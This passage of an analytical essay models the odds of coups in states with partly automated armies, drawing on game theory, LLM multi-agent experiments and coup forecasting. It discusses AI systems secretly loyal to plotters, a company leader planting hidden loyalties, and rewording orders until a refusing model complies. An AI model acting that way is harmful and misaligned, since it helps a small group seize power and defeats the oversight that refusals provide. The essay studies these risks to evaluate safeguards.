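The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment is guarded, locked up, operated by people and not connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it. Pilots control most of today's "AI-enabled" drones, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

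Steckler doesn't expect this to change quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI might overcome any one of the obstacles, but thinks it is very unlikely to overcome them all.

That last step has the same weakness as multiplying probabilities for veto players as if they were independent, because one event could remove several obstacles together. A major war, for instance, might speed up procurement, weaken testing and lead commanders to hand over more control, all within a year or two. Both Torges and Davidson et al. expect military competition to create pressure for such changes.

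Human plotters also avoid some of the obstacles. A rogue AI would have to break into Steckler's armoury, whereas a commander can order somebody to open it. Plotters don't need most of the two million troops either. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Tanks in Germany or helicopters in Korea can't affect who holds Washington on the night of a coup. A state with a low automated share overall could therefore still be vulnerable if it had automated the palace guard.

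Steckler's point is a stronger objection to the idea that a coup would need no human cooperation at all. A few robot battalions could replace the units that have to act on the first night, but the rest of the army would still have to stay in barracks. Lian (2026) similarly argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI helps autocrats already in power see what people are doing, but that they still rely on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. Until machines replace most soldiers and other enforcers too, plotters with robots will have to convince the human soldiers that the coup has already won.

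## Putting AI systems into the equations

The number of human soldiers the plotters still have to convince depends on how much of the force is automated and on what the machines do. Small changes to the tipping threshold and to the product of veto players' chances can account for this. The published models don't cover automated forces. The formulas with α below extend them to that case, but nobody has tested the formulas on a real army.

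### The tipping threshold of a partly automated army

Suppose AI systems make up a share α of the force and human officers make up the rest. The systems either all follow the plotters or all refuse, and the officers know which. The officers' payoffs and private signals are the same as before.

If the systems follow the plotters, participation is already α before any officer decides. If a share *s* of the officers then join, total participation is

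*A* = α + (1 − α)*s*.

The coup succeeds if *A* is at least θ, so it needs a share (θ − α)/(1 − α) of the officers. As in the original derivation, the officer who is indifferent between joining and staying out treats every level of participation among the officers as equally likely. At the tipping threshold, this officer therefore puts the chance of success at

1 − (θ\* − α)/(1 − α) = (1 − θ\*)/(1 − α).

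An indifferent officer's estimate must equal *k*/(*b* + *k*), and solving for θ\* gives

θ\* = α + (1 − α) × *b*/(*b* + *k*).

If the systems refuse, participation is only (1 − α)*s*, and the coup needs a share θ/(1 − α) of the officers. The condition becomes 1 − θ\*/(1 − α) = *k*/(*b* + *k*), so

θ\* = (1 − α) × *b*/(*b* + *k*).

When benefit and cost are equal, the threshold is 0.5 in an army without machines. If α is 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.8 when the machines follow the plotters and falls to 0.2 when they refuse.

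Machines that back a coup add their own strength and can also make officers more willing to join. Suppose a coup needs 70 percent of the force to succeed. In an all-human army, an officer who considers every level of participation equally likely gives the coup a 30 percent chance and stays out. If machines make up 60 percent of the force and all of them join, the coup needs only a quarter of the officers. The same officer now gives it a 75 percent chance and joins.

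The formula for machines that follow the plotters has the same form as Lukyanov and Makhmudova's formula for people who attack regardless of their signals. Each percentage point of such attackers raises the threshold by *k*/(*b* + *k*) points. Obedient machines therefore help plotters most where officers have the most to lose from failure and so are hardest to recruit.

The machines may also split, with a share *v* following the plotters and the rest refusing. The threshold is then α*v* + (1 − α) × *b*/(*b* + *k*), and automation helps the plotters only if *v* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *k*). The plotters need more than half of the machines when benefit and cost are equal, but anything over a tenth is enough when the cost is nine times the benefit.

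Officers may also be wrong about what the machines will do. Suppose the machines are secretly loyal to the plotters, but the officers expect them to refuse. If machines make up 60 percent of the force (α = 0.6) and benefit equals cost, the officers stay out against any regime stronger than 0.2. The machines can still overthrow any regime up to 0.6 by themselves. Now suppose the machines will refuse, but the plotters have convinced the officers otherwise. The officers join against any regime up to 0.8, but they are only 40 percent of the force, so the coup fails against any regime stronger than 0.4.

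| Tipping threshold when α = 0.6 and *b* = *k* | Officers expect the machines to join | Officers expect the machines to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines join** | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Machines refuse** | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Keeping the machines' loyalty secret lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, and a successful bluff raises it from 0.2 to 0.4.

Machines that defend the government lower the threshold further than machines that only refuse to join. Lukyanov and Yosifov subtract a defender's capacity from the size of the attack. If the machines always fight for the government with their full weight, the threshold becomes (1 − α) × *b*/(*b* + *k*) − α, or −0.4 in the same example. When the threshold is below zero, the machines save some regimes that would otherwise have collapsed even if no officer had joined a coup.

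### Why total control stops at 73 percent

In the constants-only version of the model that Baker and colleagues fitted to past coups, mean regime strength, *z*, is 0.4, its standard deviation, τ, is 1, and the average threshold is about 0.27. A coup then has about a 45 percent chance of success. Substituting 0.27 for *b*/(*b* + *k*) in the formulas with α gives the chance in an automated army. At α = 0.6, it is 62 percent if the machines follow the plotters and 38 percent if they refuse. At α = 1, when no human officers remain, the corresponding chances are 73 and 34 percent.

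The 73 percent figure is strange because it means that more than a quarter of coups fail even when every soldier, tank and drone obeys the plotters. This happens because, with *z* at 0.4 and τ at 1, 27 percent of regimes survive even if the whole force joins. Machines that always refuse can't push the success rate below 34 percent, because that share of regimes falls even if nobody joins.

These shares depend on τ, which Baker and colleagues set to 1 for convenience. Setting τ to 0.2 and lowering *z* to 0.3 gives the same 45 percent success rate but completely different forecasts for automated armies.

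| Army | τ = 1, *z* = 0.4 | τ = 0.2, *z* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 45% | 45% |
| α = 0.6, machines follow the plotters | 62% | 97% |
| α = 0.6, machines refuse | 38% | 18% |
| α = 1, machines follow the plotters | 73% | Over 99% |
| α = 1, machines refuse | 34% | 7% |

Each change has the same direction in both columns, but its size depends on an arbitrary scale. There may be a real cap on the plotters' chances, because a foreign army might intervene or the population might refuse to work for the new rulers. But an estimate of that cap would have to come from evidence about such cases. The limits change even within Baker and colleagues' own work. When they also estimate signal noise, *z* is 0.073, and the limits become 47 and 82 percent.

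The yearly risk also depends on when plotters act. Under Baker and colleagues' rule, automation leaves the chance of an attempt at 7.8 percent a year. With τ at 1 and α at 0.6, the yearly chance of a successful coup rises from 3.5 percent to 4.8 percent if the machines follow the plotters, or falls to 3.0 percent if they refuse. If plotters instead wait for acceptable odds, machines that obey them would mostly lead to more attempts, and the share of attempts that succeed might stay near 45 percent.

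### One system in place of five people

In the veto-player model, eight people who each acquiesce independently with probability 0.8 let a coup through 17 percent of the time. Suppose one AI system takes over the work of five of them and acquiesces with probability *r*. The three remaining people all acquiesce with probability 0.8³, so the coup's chance of success is

Pr(success given an attempt) = 0.512*r*.

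A system that acquiesces as often as each person it replaced raises the chance from 17 to 41 percent. One that acquiesces 5 percent of the time lowers it to under 3 percent. The chance stays the same if the system acquiesces about 33 percent of the time, which is the probability that all five people would have acquiesced (0.8⁵). Automation therefore lowers the risk only if the system refuses more than two thirds of the time, although each person it replaced refused only a fifth of the time.

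More generally, a system that replaces *m* people who each acquiesce with probability *a* has to keep *r* below *a*ᵐ, so it has to refuse more reliably as it takes over more vetoes. With *a* at 0.8, the limit on *r* is 0.8 for one person, 0.64 for two and 0.17 for all eight.

Depending on how the system works, *r* may be the machine's rate of compliance, or the chance that a minister, an engineer or a foreign supplier goes along. It also has to cover the whole coup, not just one request. If a model independently refuses each wording of an order 95 percent of the time, trying eight wordings raises *r* to 0.34, which is already above the break-even value.

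The break-even value assumes that the eight people would have decided independently. If they would all have followed the same cue, the five who left added no further check, and a machine that ignores the cue is an improvement if it has any chance of refusing.

| How the people decide | Success before automation | Success after | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 17% | 0.512*r* | 0.33 |
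| Even mixture | 48% | 0.656*r* | 0.74 |
| All move as one | 80% | 0.8*r* | 1 |

If officials follow a common cue half of the time and decide independently otherwise, a system that acquiesces half of the time would lower the risk from 48 to 33 percent. If the officials always decided independently, the same system would raise it from 17 to 26 percent. Whether automation makes a state safer therefore depends as much on how the officials it replaces would have decided as on how the system behaves.

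### What would a machine gain or lose?

An AI system has no career and doesn't fear prison, so *b* and *k* may not apply to it. The formulas with α avoid this problem by fixing in advance what the machines do, which leaves *b* and *k* to apply only to the officers. But a real system might join a coup in some circumstances and refuse in others, and a forecaster would then need a different rule for its behaviour.

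Researchers could look for that rule by offering AI systems rewards and penalties in a game. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI agents played 20 rounds of a sharing game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a common pool, which grew by 60 percent before the agents divided it equally. The group earned the most when every agent contributed all its tokens, but each agent could earn more for itself by keeping its own.

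Agents running xAI's Grok 3 contributed in 16 percent of cases without a manager, and in 100 percent when the group had a manager who could take tokens from them. The threat of punishment could explain the increase, but so could communication, because the groups with a manager could also exchange messages. In a separate comparison, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 percent. The experiment also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. It is therefore weak evidence that penalties affect AI agents in the way *k* affects officers.

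Automation may also change *b* and *k* for the officers who remain. If plotters divide the same rewards among 40 percent as many officers, each officer's *b* is two and a half times as large. If benefit and cost were equal before, *b*/(*b* + *k*) rises from 0.5 to 0.71. At α = 0.6, this raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.89 if the machines join, and from 0.2 to 0.29 if they refuse. But *b* could also fall if officers expect machines to replace them after the coup.

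### Copies that make the same mistake

In the global game, the officers' separate errors cancel out across a large army, so the share who join depends only on how strong the regime really is. But copies of one AI model that receive the same information will tend to make the same mistake, so a single misjudgment can move the whole share α at once. The same coup against the same regime might then succeed on one day and fail on another.

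Forecasting tests give some idea of how strongly AI systems' errors are linked. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. The correlation between two agents' errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical) averaged 0.68 for agents running the same model and 0.40 for agents running models from different families.

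A government that buys AI systems from several suppliers gets less independence between them than it might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), different models agree with one another more than with the truth, especially if they are large or come from the same company.

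These correlations can go into the formula for veto players who sometimes act as a single player, λ*a* + (1 − λ)*a*ⁿ, because λ is also the correlation between any two players' choices. Suppose plotters need five AI systems to acquiesce, and each does so 10 percent of the time. If the systems are independent, all five acquiesce once in 100,000 attempts. If λ is 0.68, all five acquiesce about 7 percent of the time, and if it is 0.40, about 4 percent. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make a set of safeguards look thousands of times stronger than it is.

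Forecasting errors are only a stand-in for failures to refuse an unlawful order, so 4 and 7 percent should not be read as estimates for a real army. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Many models get hard questions wrong simply because the questions are hard. That matters to researchers studying whether models think alike, but it would not make a government much safer, because an order disguised well enough to fool all five systems would let the coup go ahead whatever the reason for their agreement.

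### When one block sways the rest

Copies of an AI system that all act on one shared impression are closer to a single large player than to a crowd of small ones. Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) studied such a player in an attack on a currency, in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* In their model, one large trader and many small ones each decide whether to sell, and the central bank gives up its fixed exchange rate if enough of them do. Both the large trader and the small ones gain from a successful attack.

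In an army, the fleet corresponds to the large trader and the officers to the small ones. The threshold depends on whether the officers can see what the fleet does and whether the fleet knows more than they do about the regime's strength. The table uses the results of Corsetti and colleagues to calculate thresholds for a fleet that makes up 60 percent of the force, when benefit and cost are equal. Without a fleet, the threshold would be 0.5.

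| What the officers see | Fleet knows much more than they do | Fleet knows much less than they do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until they have chosen | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fleet joins the coup | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fleet stays out | 0 | 0.2 |

The formulas with α give the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 for a visible but poorly informed fleet. The officers see which side the fleet is on but learn nothing from its choice about how strong the regime is, so they only have to account for its weight.

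If the fleet has much better information than the officers, they ignore their own impressions and copy it, whether it joins the coup or stays out. If it joins, the coup succeeds against any regime that the whole force could bring down. In this extreme case, a fleet that makes up 5 percent of the force would have the same effect as one that makes up 60 percent. The formulas with α would badly underestimate such a fleet's influence because they measure only its size.

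If officers trusted a surveillance system's assessment of who was winning, and could all see it, the system could sway an army without controlling any weapons. Machines that obey whoever holds the command codes wouldn't have this influence, because the side they took would reveal only who holds the codes.

Real officers may not follow so readily. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (2023) drops the assumption that the small players correctly predict one another's behaviour. The large player may then not attack for fear that they won't coordinate, and if it does attack, it may fail. The small players may also attack after the large player decides not to, because they aren't sure why it held back.

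Corsetti and colleagues expect a large trader to have the opposite effect, making attacks less likely, if it would rather the currency survived. An automated palace guard that works for the ruler would be such a player. If the officers can't see when the guard will act, the model may again have several equilibria. This happens in an example from Lukyanov and Yosifov, where the hidden defender can cancel out an attack by 80 percent of the attackers.

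### Language models playing strategic games

Several experiments in 2026 tested how groups of language models behave when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. They test whether AI agents behave like the players in these coup models, but they provide very little evidence about armed forces and no value for *r*. The agents played for points or simulated money, and none had to choose between a government and people trying to overthrow it.

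*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a global game. Fifty agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 each decided whether to join a project at a publicly announced cost. Each agent had a private value for the project, and the payoff from joining rose with the number of others who joined. In equilibrium, agents join if their private value is above a certain cutoff.

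The equilibrium explained about 85 percent of the variation in how many agents joined when their payoffs depended only weakly on one another, but only 33 percent when the dependence was three times as strong. The theory predicted that participation would fall by ten agents for each step up in cost, but it fell by about four. The theory was therefore least accurate when guessing what others would do mattered most, as it does in a coup.

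Liu and colleagues also let the agents see earlier rounds. With strong dependence and steadily rising costs, three rounds of history cut the typical error from about 11 participants to 6. In one pattern where costs jumped up and down, the error fell only from about 19 to 14. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were extending past trends more than they were reasoning about one another. But history helped a good deal in another irregular pattern, so the evidence is mixed. Agents that rely on trends would still have little past data to use in their first coup.

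Bank runs resemble coups in that each depositor has reason to withdraw if enough others do. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, had 15 agents decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The agents in each group all ran the same model and couldn't communicate. The bank could have survived if they had kept their money in, but it failed in 77 percent of 35 runs across seven models, including every run with four of the models.

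So copies of one model don't automatically settle on the outcome that is best for all of them, and an automated army might abandon a government it could have saved. The 77 percent failure rate isn't typical, because Fu and colleagues deliberately placed the bank close to its tipping point. When depositors could form coalitions whose members committed their money and could see one another's positions, the bank failed in only 26 percent of runs. The coalitions worked best when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

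Messages also made a difference in a game about war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. An agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked. Each of four models played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for 320 games in all.

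| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Under the basic rules, wars between two agents nearly always began in the first period. Letting the agents exchange non-binding messages reduced the share of games that ended in war by about a third. An army of machines that can communicate could therefore behave very differently from the same machines without communication, even if *b* and *k* stayed the same.

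The game differs from a coup in that an agent that attacked alone got its best result, whereas an officer who joins a coup alone usually ends up in prison. Chupilkin cautions against applying the results to real states. The four models differed widely in how readily they attacked, so a government that replaced one model with another could change the odds of a coup without changing anything else about its army.

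## Whether the resulting probabilities can be used

The formulas for automated armies produce a percentage from any inputs, however poor. Before acting on that percentage, a government would want to know how accurate such forecasts have been, which requires a way to score them.

A good forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. In Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, political scientists Andreas Beger and Michael Ward explain that ten countries with a 10 percent risk each should produce about one coup attempt between them. Their highest forecast for that year was 12 percent, for Burundi.

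Besides being calibrated, a useful forecast has to discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the states that go on to have coups than to the others. If 2 percent of states have a coup each year, a forecaster who says "2 percent" for every state is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which states are in danger. *Expert Political Judgment* calls such a forecaster a fence sitter. A useful forecast also has to be more accurate than the base rate, the frequency of past coups, which anyone can look up.

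### Why "never" is hard to beat

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the coup happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the coup happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose two of 100 states have a coup this year. One is among ten states that a forecaster considered risky, and the other is among the remaining 90.

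| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every state | 0.0200 |
| 2% for every state (the base rate) | 0.0196 |
| 10% for the ten risky states, 1.1% for the rest | 0.0189 |

The last forecaster has identified a group of states with nine times the risk of the others, yet its Brier score is less than 4 percent better than the base rate's. A forecaster who always gives coups a probability of zero scores almost as well. A low Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the base rate's score.

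The share of correct calls is even more misleading. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, modelled the removal of leaders against their countries' own rules, whether by coup, revolt, mass protest or assassination. Their data cover up to 168 countries, month by month, from 2001 to 2014. With the alarm threshold set at a monthly probability of 0.43 percent, their model caught 22 of the 44 months in which such a change occurred and raised 2,199 false alarms. By these counts it was right 91.4 percent of the time. (The paper's text gives 98.8 percent, which doesn't match its table.) Always predicting no change would have been right 99.8 percent of the time.

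A stricter threshold of 1.6 percent caught only 4 of the 44 but produced just 77 false alarms, 38 of them within six months of a real change. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed coup is than a false alarm.

Forecasters often judge a model by the area under the curve, or AUC, which doesn't require choosing an alarm level. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with an event above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Beger and colleagues' model scored 0.84 on months they had not used to fit it. That is good, but the test period contained only 8 months with an event, against 3,764 without.

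### Forecasting coups from country traits

Ward and Beger have also made forecasts before knowing the outcome, which is a harder test. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) describes the six-month forecasts they began issuing in 2014 for the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds. They combined seven statistical models, each covering a theme such as protest, financial trouble or unrest in neighbouring countries.

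A forecast delivered on 8 May 2014 put Thailand among the five countries at greatest risk, and two weeks later the Thai army seized power. The ranking was impressive, but a reader of Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) pointed out that the forecast also gave Thailand a 91 percent chance of no irregular change. Beger agreed, and replied that probabilities for such rare events are always low.

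For the first half of 2015, the highest probability for any country was 5.8 percent, for Burkina Faso. Yemen was not in the top five, and its troubles led the forecasters to publish a post-mortem, Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015). The forecast may not have been wrong, since one coup doesn't confirm a model that put the country's risk at 9 percent or refute one that put it at 2 percent.

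Beger and Ward later forecast coups alone. They tested their method on forecasts for 2010 to 2019, a period with 18 coup attempts in their data. According to Predictive Heuristics, the AUC was 0.81. Averaged over strict and lax alarm levels, roughly 4.7 percent of alarms proved correct, which is about four times the 1.2 percent expected from guessing but still means that about 20 of every 21 alarms were false.

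These forecasts can provide the quantity that game models try to explain, which is the chance that an attempted coup succeeds. For 2017, Beger and Ward gave Turkey a 4 percent chance of a successful coup and a 6 percent chance of a failed one. An attempt there would therefore have had about a 40 percent chance of success, an estimate that requires no theory of what officers believe.

The Economist's *How to predict a coup* described another system, CoupCast, as perhaps the most rigorous forecast of sudden regime changes. Curtis Bell developed it at the nonprofit One Earth Future, using machine learning. The nonprofit's executive director came to doubt that the predictions could affect policy much, and in December 2021 the project moved to the University of Central Florida. Jonathan Powell, whose list of coups most researchers start from, now directs it, and a relaunch was planned for spring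 2025.

*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a recent LSE student project, used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and found that the military's influence in government was by far the best predictor. The students' models completely missed the assault on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023. Because the models rely on signs of politicised armies and weak institutions, they leave a serious gap in forecasting for automated states, where a self-coup may be the greater danger.

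The LSE students also write that Haiti's predicted probability in 2024, about 0.3, was relatively low, although it was unusually high for Haiti and a coup followed within weeks. But 0.3 would be very high for a calibrated forecast, since Beger and Ward's highest probability for 2017 was 0.12. These numbers are better read as scores than as probabilities, and the students call their work a screening tool, not a forecast.

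A forecaster also can't simply build a model from the best-supported causes of coups. Gassebner and colleagues ran their three million regressions because researchers had proposed about a hundred causes without agreeing on a standard model. They checked whether each factor's link to coups held when they changed the other factors in the regression. This tests robustness within the data, and a robust factor may still add little to a forecast. Parus Analytics, a political forecasting firm, says in its slides that models built on significance tests don't predict well, citing a 2010 study by Ward, Greenhill and Bakke.

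Coup probabilities can also come from crowds of forecasters. For the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 95 people estimated the chance of a successful coup on the continent within six months. Their final estimate was 28 percent, and soldiers in Madagascar then took power. In another round of the question, the crowd's final estimate was 49 percent. Asking about a whole continent avoids the problem that coups are rare in any one country, but the resulting probability doesn't identify which governments are at risk.

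### Game theorists as forecasters

All of these systems are reduced-form models or human judgement. The best-known forecasts from game theory come from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, one of the creators of selectorate theory. In his older model, experts estimate each player's position on an issue, attention to the issue, and influence over the outcome. For each pair of players, the model calculates whether each would gain by challenging the other, then uses the results to predict where the dispute will settle.

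Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, told the writer of an article carried by the Hoover Institution that the agency had tested the model on scores of issues before the outcomes occurred and that it was accurate 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, admits that the meaning of this figure is "not as clear as I would like". The experts who supplied the inputs also predicted the right direction about 90 percent of the time. The model was more precise, predicting the exact outcome in about 60 percent of cases, about twice as often as the experts.

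Bueno de Mesquita then tested a newer model on 162 European Union decisions, each placed on a scale from 0 to 100. Its average error was 22.8 points, compared with 30.2 for the older model and 22.5 for an average of the players' opening positions, weighted by influence and attention. The political scientist Christopher Achen had already found that this weighted average did as well as more complex models. But the newer model had a smaller median error (12.7 points against 14.4), and it did clearly better on nine decisions for which experts had supplied all of its inputs.

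Bueno de Mesquita argues that EU bargaining is too cooperative to suit a theory of coercion. A coup should suit the theory better. But success at predicting where a negotiation will settle is weak evidence of skill at estimating the probability of a rare event.

Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compared game theorists' forecasts of decisions in six real conflicts with other people's. Green disguised the conflicts, which included a nurses' pay dispute, and asked game theorists and a second group, mostly students using unaided judgement, to pick the actual decisions from a list. A third group, also mostly students, acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, and Green took the decisions they reached as their forecasts.

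| Method | Correct, six conflicts (2002) | Correct, eight conflicts (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 32% |
| Role-playing | 64% | 62% |

In the first study, the game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came from one conflict, about a drug company's board, in which 84 percent of them were right. On the other five they averaged 28 percent, about the same as the 27 percent expected from picking at random across the whole study. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the design had favoured the game theorists, so even their small lead might not be real. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, added three conflicts of types that game theorists said they preferred, and the lead disappeared.

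Green's study tested game theorists more than it tested game theory. Only 21 of the 558 people he first contacted sent usable forecasts, and economics students gave the forecasters an average of 2.2 out of 10 for how much game theory they had applied. Still, the results suggest that having officers act out the night of a coup might reveal more about what a garrison would do than asking a theorist to solve for the equilibrium.

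Only some of these results come from cases that played no part in building the model.

| Work | Tested on unseen cases? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues | Yes, on a separate test period | AUC of 0.84 |
| Predictive Heuristics, coup attempts | Yes, for 2010–2019 | AUC of 0.81 |
| Gassebner and colleagues | No | A few robust factors |
| Bueno de Mesquita, older model | Yes, before the outcomes | Exact in about 60% of cases |
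| Bueno de Mesquita, newer model | On past decisions | Average error similar to a weighted mean |
| Green, game theorists | Yes, on disguised conflicts | No better than students |
| Baker and colleagues | No | Full version overestimates success by 14 points |

The best evidence of skill at forecasting coups comes from models that rank countries by their traits. No one has shown that a coordination game or a count of veto players can forecast coups it wasn't fitted to.

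### A forecast for an imaginary state

Suppose a state has automated part of its army and somebody asks for the yearly chance that a group seizes power. The group has to exist, keep its plan secret until it strikes, and then win:

Pr(seizure) = Pr(a capable group wants power) × Pr(the plot stays secret) × Pr(success).

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group wants to seize power this year | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
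| The plot stays secret | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The seizure succeeds | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| **Yearly chance of a seizure** | **0.02%** | **0.3%** | **3.3%** |

The extreme values for secrecy assume plots of 50 and 5 members, each with a 2 percent chance of leaking. The extreme values for success are the fitted model's limits when machines always refuse and when they always obey, and the middle value is the historical success rate. The middle value for secrecy and all the values for the first input are guesses.

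The highest answer is about 134 times the lowest. Changing one input at a time, while keeping the other two at their middle values, shows where this spread comes from.

| Input that changes | Yearly chance of a seizure | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group wants power | 0.06% to 1.5% | 25 |
| Secrecy | 0.18% to 0.45% | 2.5 |
| Success | 0.20% to 0.44% | 2.1 |

The highest answer is about seven doublings above the lowest, and the first input accounts for more than four and a half of them. If the spread of regime strength, τ, is 0.2 instead of 1, the chance of success ranges from 7 to over 99 percent, a fifteenfold difference, but the first input still matters most.

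The models are least useful for estimating how often coups are attempted. A veto-player model begins after someone has made a move, so it does not estimate this rate. The fitted coordination game does, but it attributes most of the long decline in attempts to the passage of time. Forecasts from country traits do better, but they are fitted to a period when the groups capable of a coup were nearly always soldiers. If AI lets a company's executives or a handful of engineers attempt one, forecasters will have no record of how often such people want to.

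Multiplying the inputs also assumes that they are independent. Suppose that in half of the states automation makes everything easier for plotters, so all three inputs are high, and that in the other half all three are low. The average chance of a seizure is then about 1.7 percent a year. A forecaster who averaged each input separately and multiplied the averages would get 0.9 percent.

Multiplying the average chance of secrecy by the average chance of success can also overstate the risk, because a plot of 5 people is easier to keep secret than a plot of 50 but may be less likely to succeed. If small plots have the best odds of secrecy and the worst odds of success, and large plots the reverse, the result is about a fifth too high.

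When plotters wait for good odds, a system that makes coups easier may raise the first input instead of the third. A forecaster who raised only the third would then be adjusting the wrong input, and one who raised both might count the same change twice.

### Tom Davidson's 10 percent

Tom Davidson, who led the paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years at about 10 percent in a July 2025 interview, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). He would have said around 2 percent based on existing political trends alone, without AI, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Asked about the next five years, he saw a risk but gave no number.

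He gave 10 percent again a few weeks later, in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), and called it "very made up". He considered some things fairly likely, such as a few companies controlling the most powerful AI. He was less sure that a company's leader would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that the technical side of the plan would work. He suggested 40 percent for each of two such steps, which makes 16 percent, and put the result roughly in the range of 10 percent. Then he wondered whether it should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the executive branch. If each route independently had a 16 percent chance, the total would be 29 percent.

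Ten percent over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year, very close to the middle figure for the imaginary state. The match is not evidence for either figure, because the middle figure rests on a guess of 1 percent for the first input, and the low and high figures would come to 0.7 and 63 percent over 30 years. Davidson's estimate depends on the same judgement about who would want to try, though he at least makes it openly. His two numbers are more informative together than separately, because they imply that AI multiplies the risk by about five.

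A panel of experts can show how widely such judgements vary, though it may not make them more accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. The median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of them would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That estimate covers more than coups, since a country can also become authoritarian slowly and by lawful steps.

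### Uses that need less than a probability

Someone choosing between two designs for the same army may not need to estimate the chance that a group wants power. If plotters have a 60 percent chance of success against one design and 30 percent against the other, and the designs don't differ in other ways, the first is twice as dangerous whether the chance that a group wants power is 0.2 percent or 5 percent. If better odds also lead more plotters to try, the difference in danger is even larger.

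A ranking of designs for automated armies can still reverse when an assumption changes, such as whether the officials that an AI system replaced would have decided independently, or whether the danger is an ordinary coup or a self-coup. A ranking is worth acting on only if it holds under every assumption that a critic could reasonably make, and an analyst should say which assumptions would reverse it. The good AUC scores don't show that such a ranking is reliable, because they come from ranking countries.

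The limits of 34 and 73 percent are less reliable than they look because they depend on an arbitrary choice of τ. A more reliable bound follows from logic alone. If a seizure needs several players to acquiesce, its chance of success can't exceed the chance that the least willing player acquiesces. For example, a seizure that needs the acquiescence of a system that acquiesces 5 percent of the time has at most a 5 percent chance of success, even if everyone else always acquiesces.

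This bound holds however closely the players' choices are linked, so it avoids the hardest assumption in the product formula. But the plotters must actually need the system, and the 5 percent has to cover the whole coup, including attempts to retrain or bypass the system. Without a necessary player who is unlikely to acquiesce, the bound is loose. If eight players each acquiesce 80 percent of the time and we assume nothing about how their choices are linked, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent.

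The models are probably most useful for calculating break-even values. Nobody knows how often a military AI system would acquiesce in a coup, but under the formula for replacing five independent officials with one system, the system lowers the risk only if it acquiesces less than a third of the time. Testers can try to determine whether a system's rate is below that threshold, which is easier than measuring the rate exactly. If the rate is above even the most lenient threshold, the system can be rejected without a forecast.

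A similar calculation works for the frequency of attempts. Suppose automated systems that refuse to join coups cut an attempt's chance of success from 45 to 18 percent. The state is then safer unless attempts become more than two and a half times as common. People who disagree about the risk of a coup can argue about whether such an increase is plausible.

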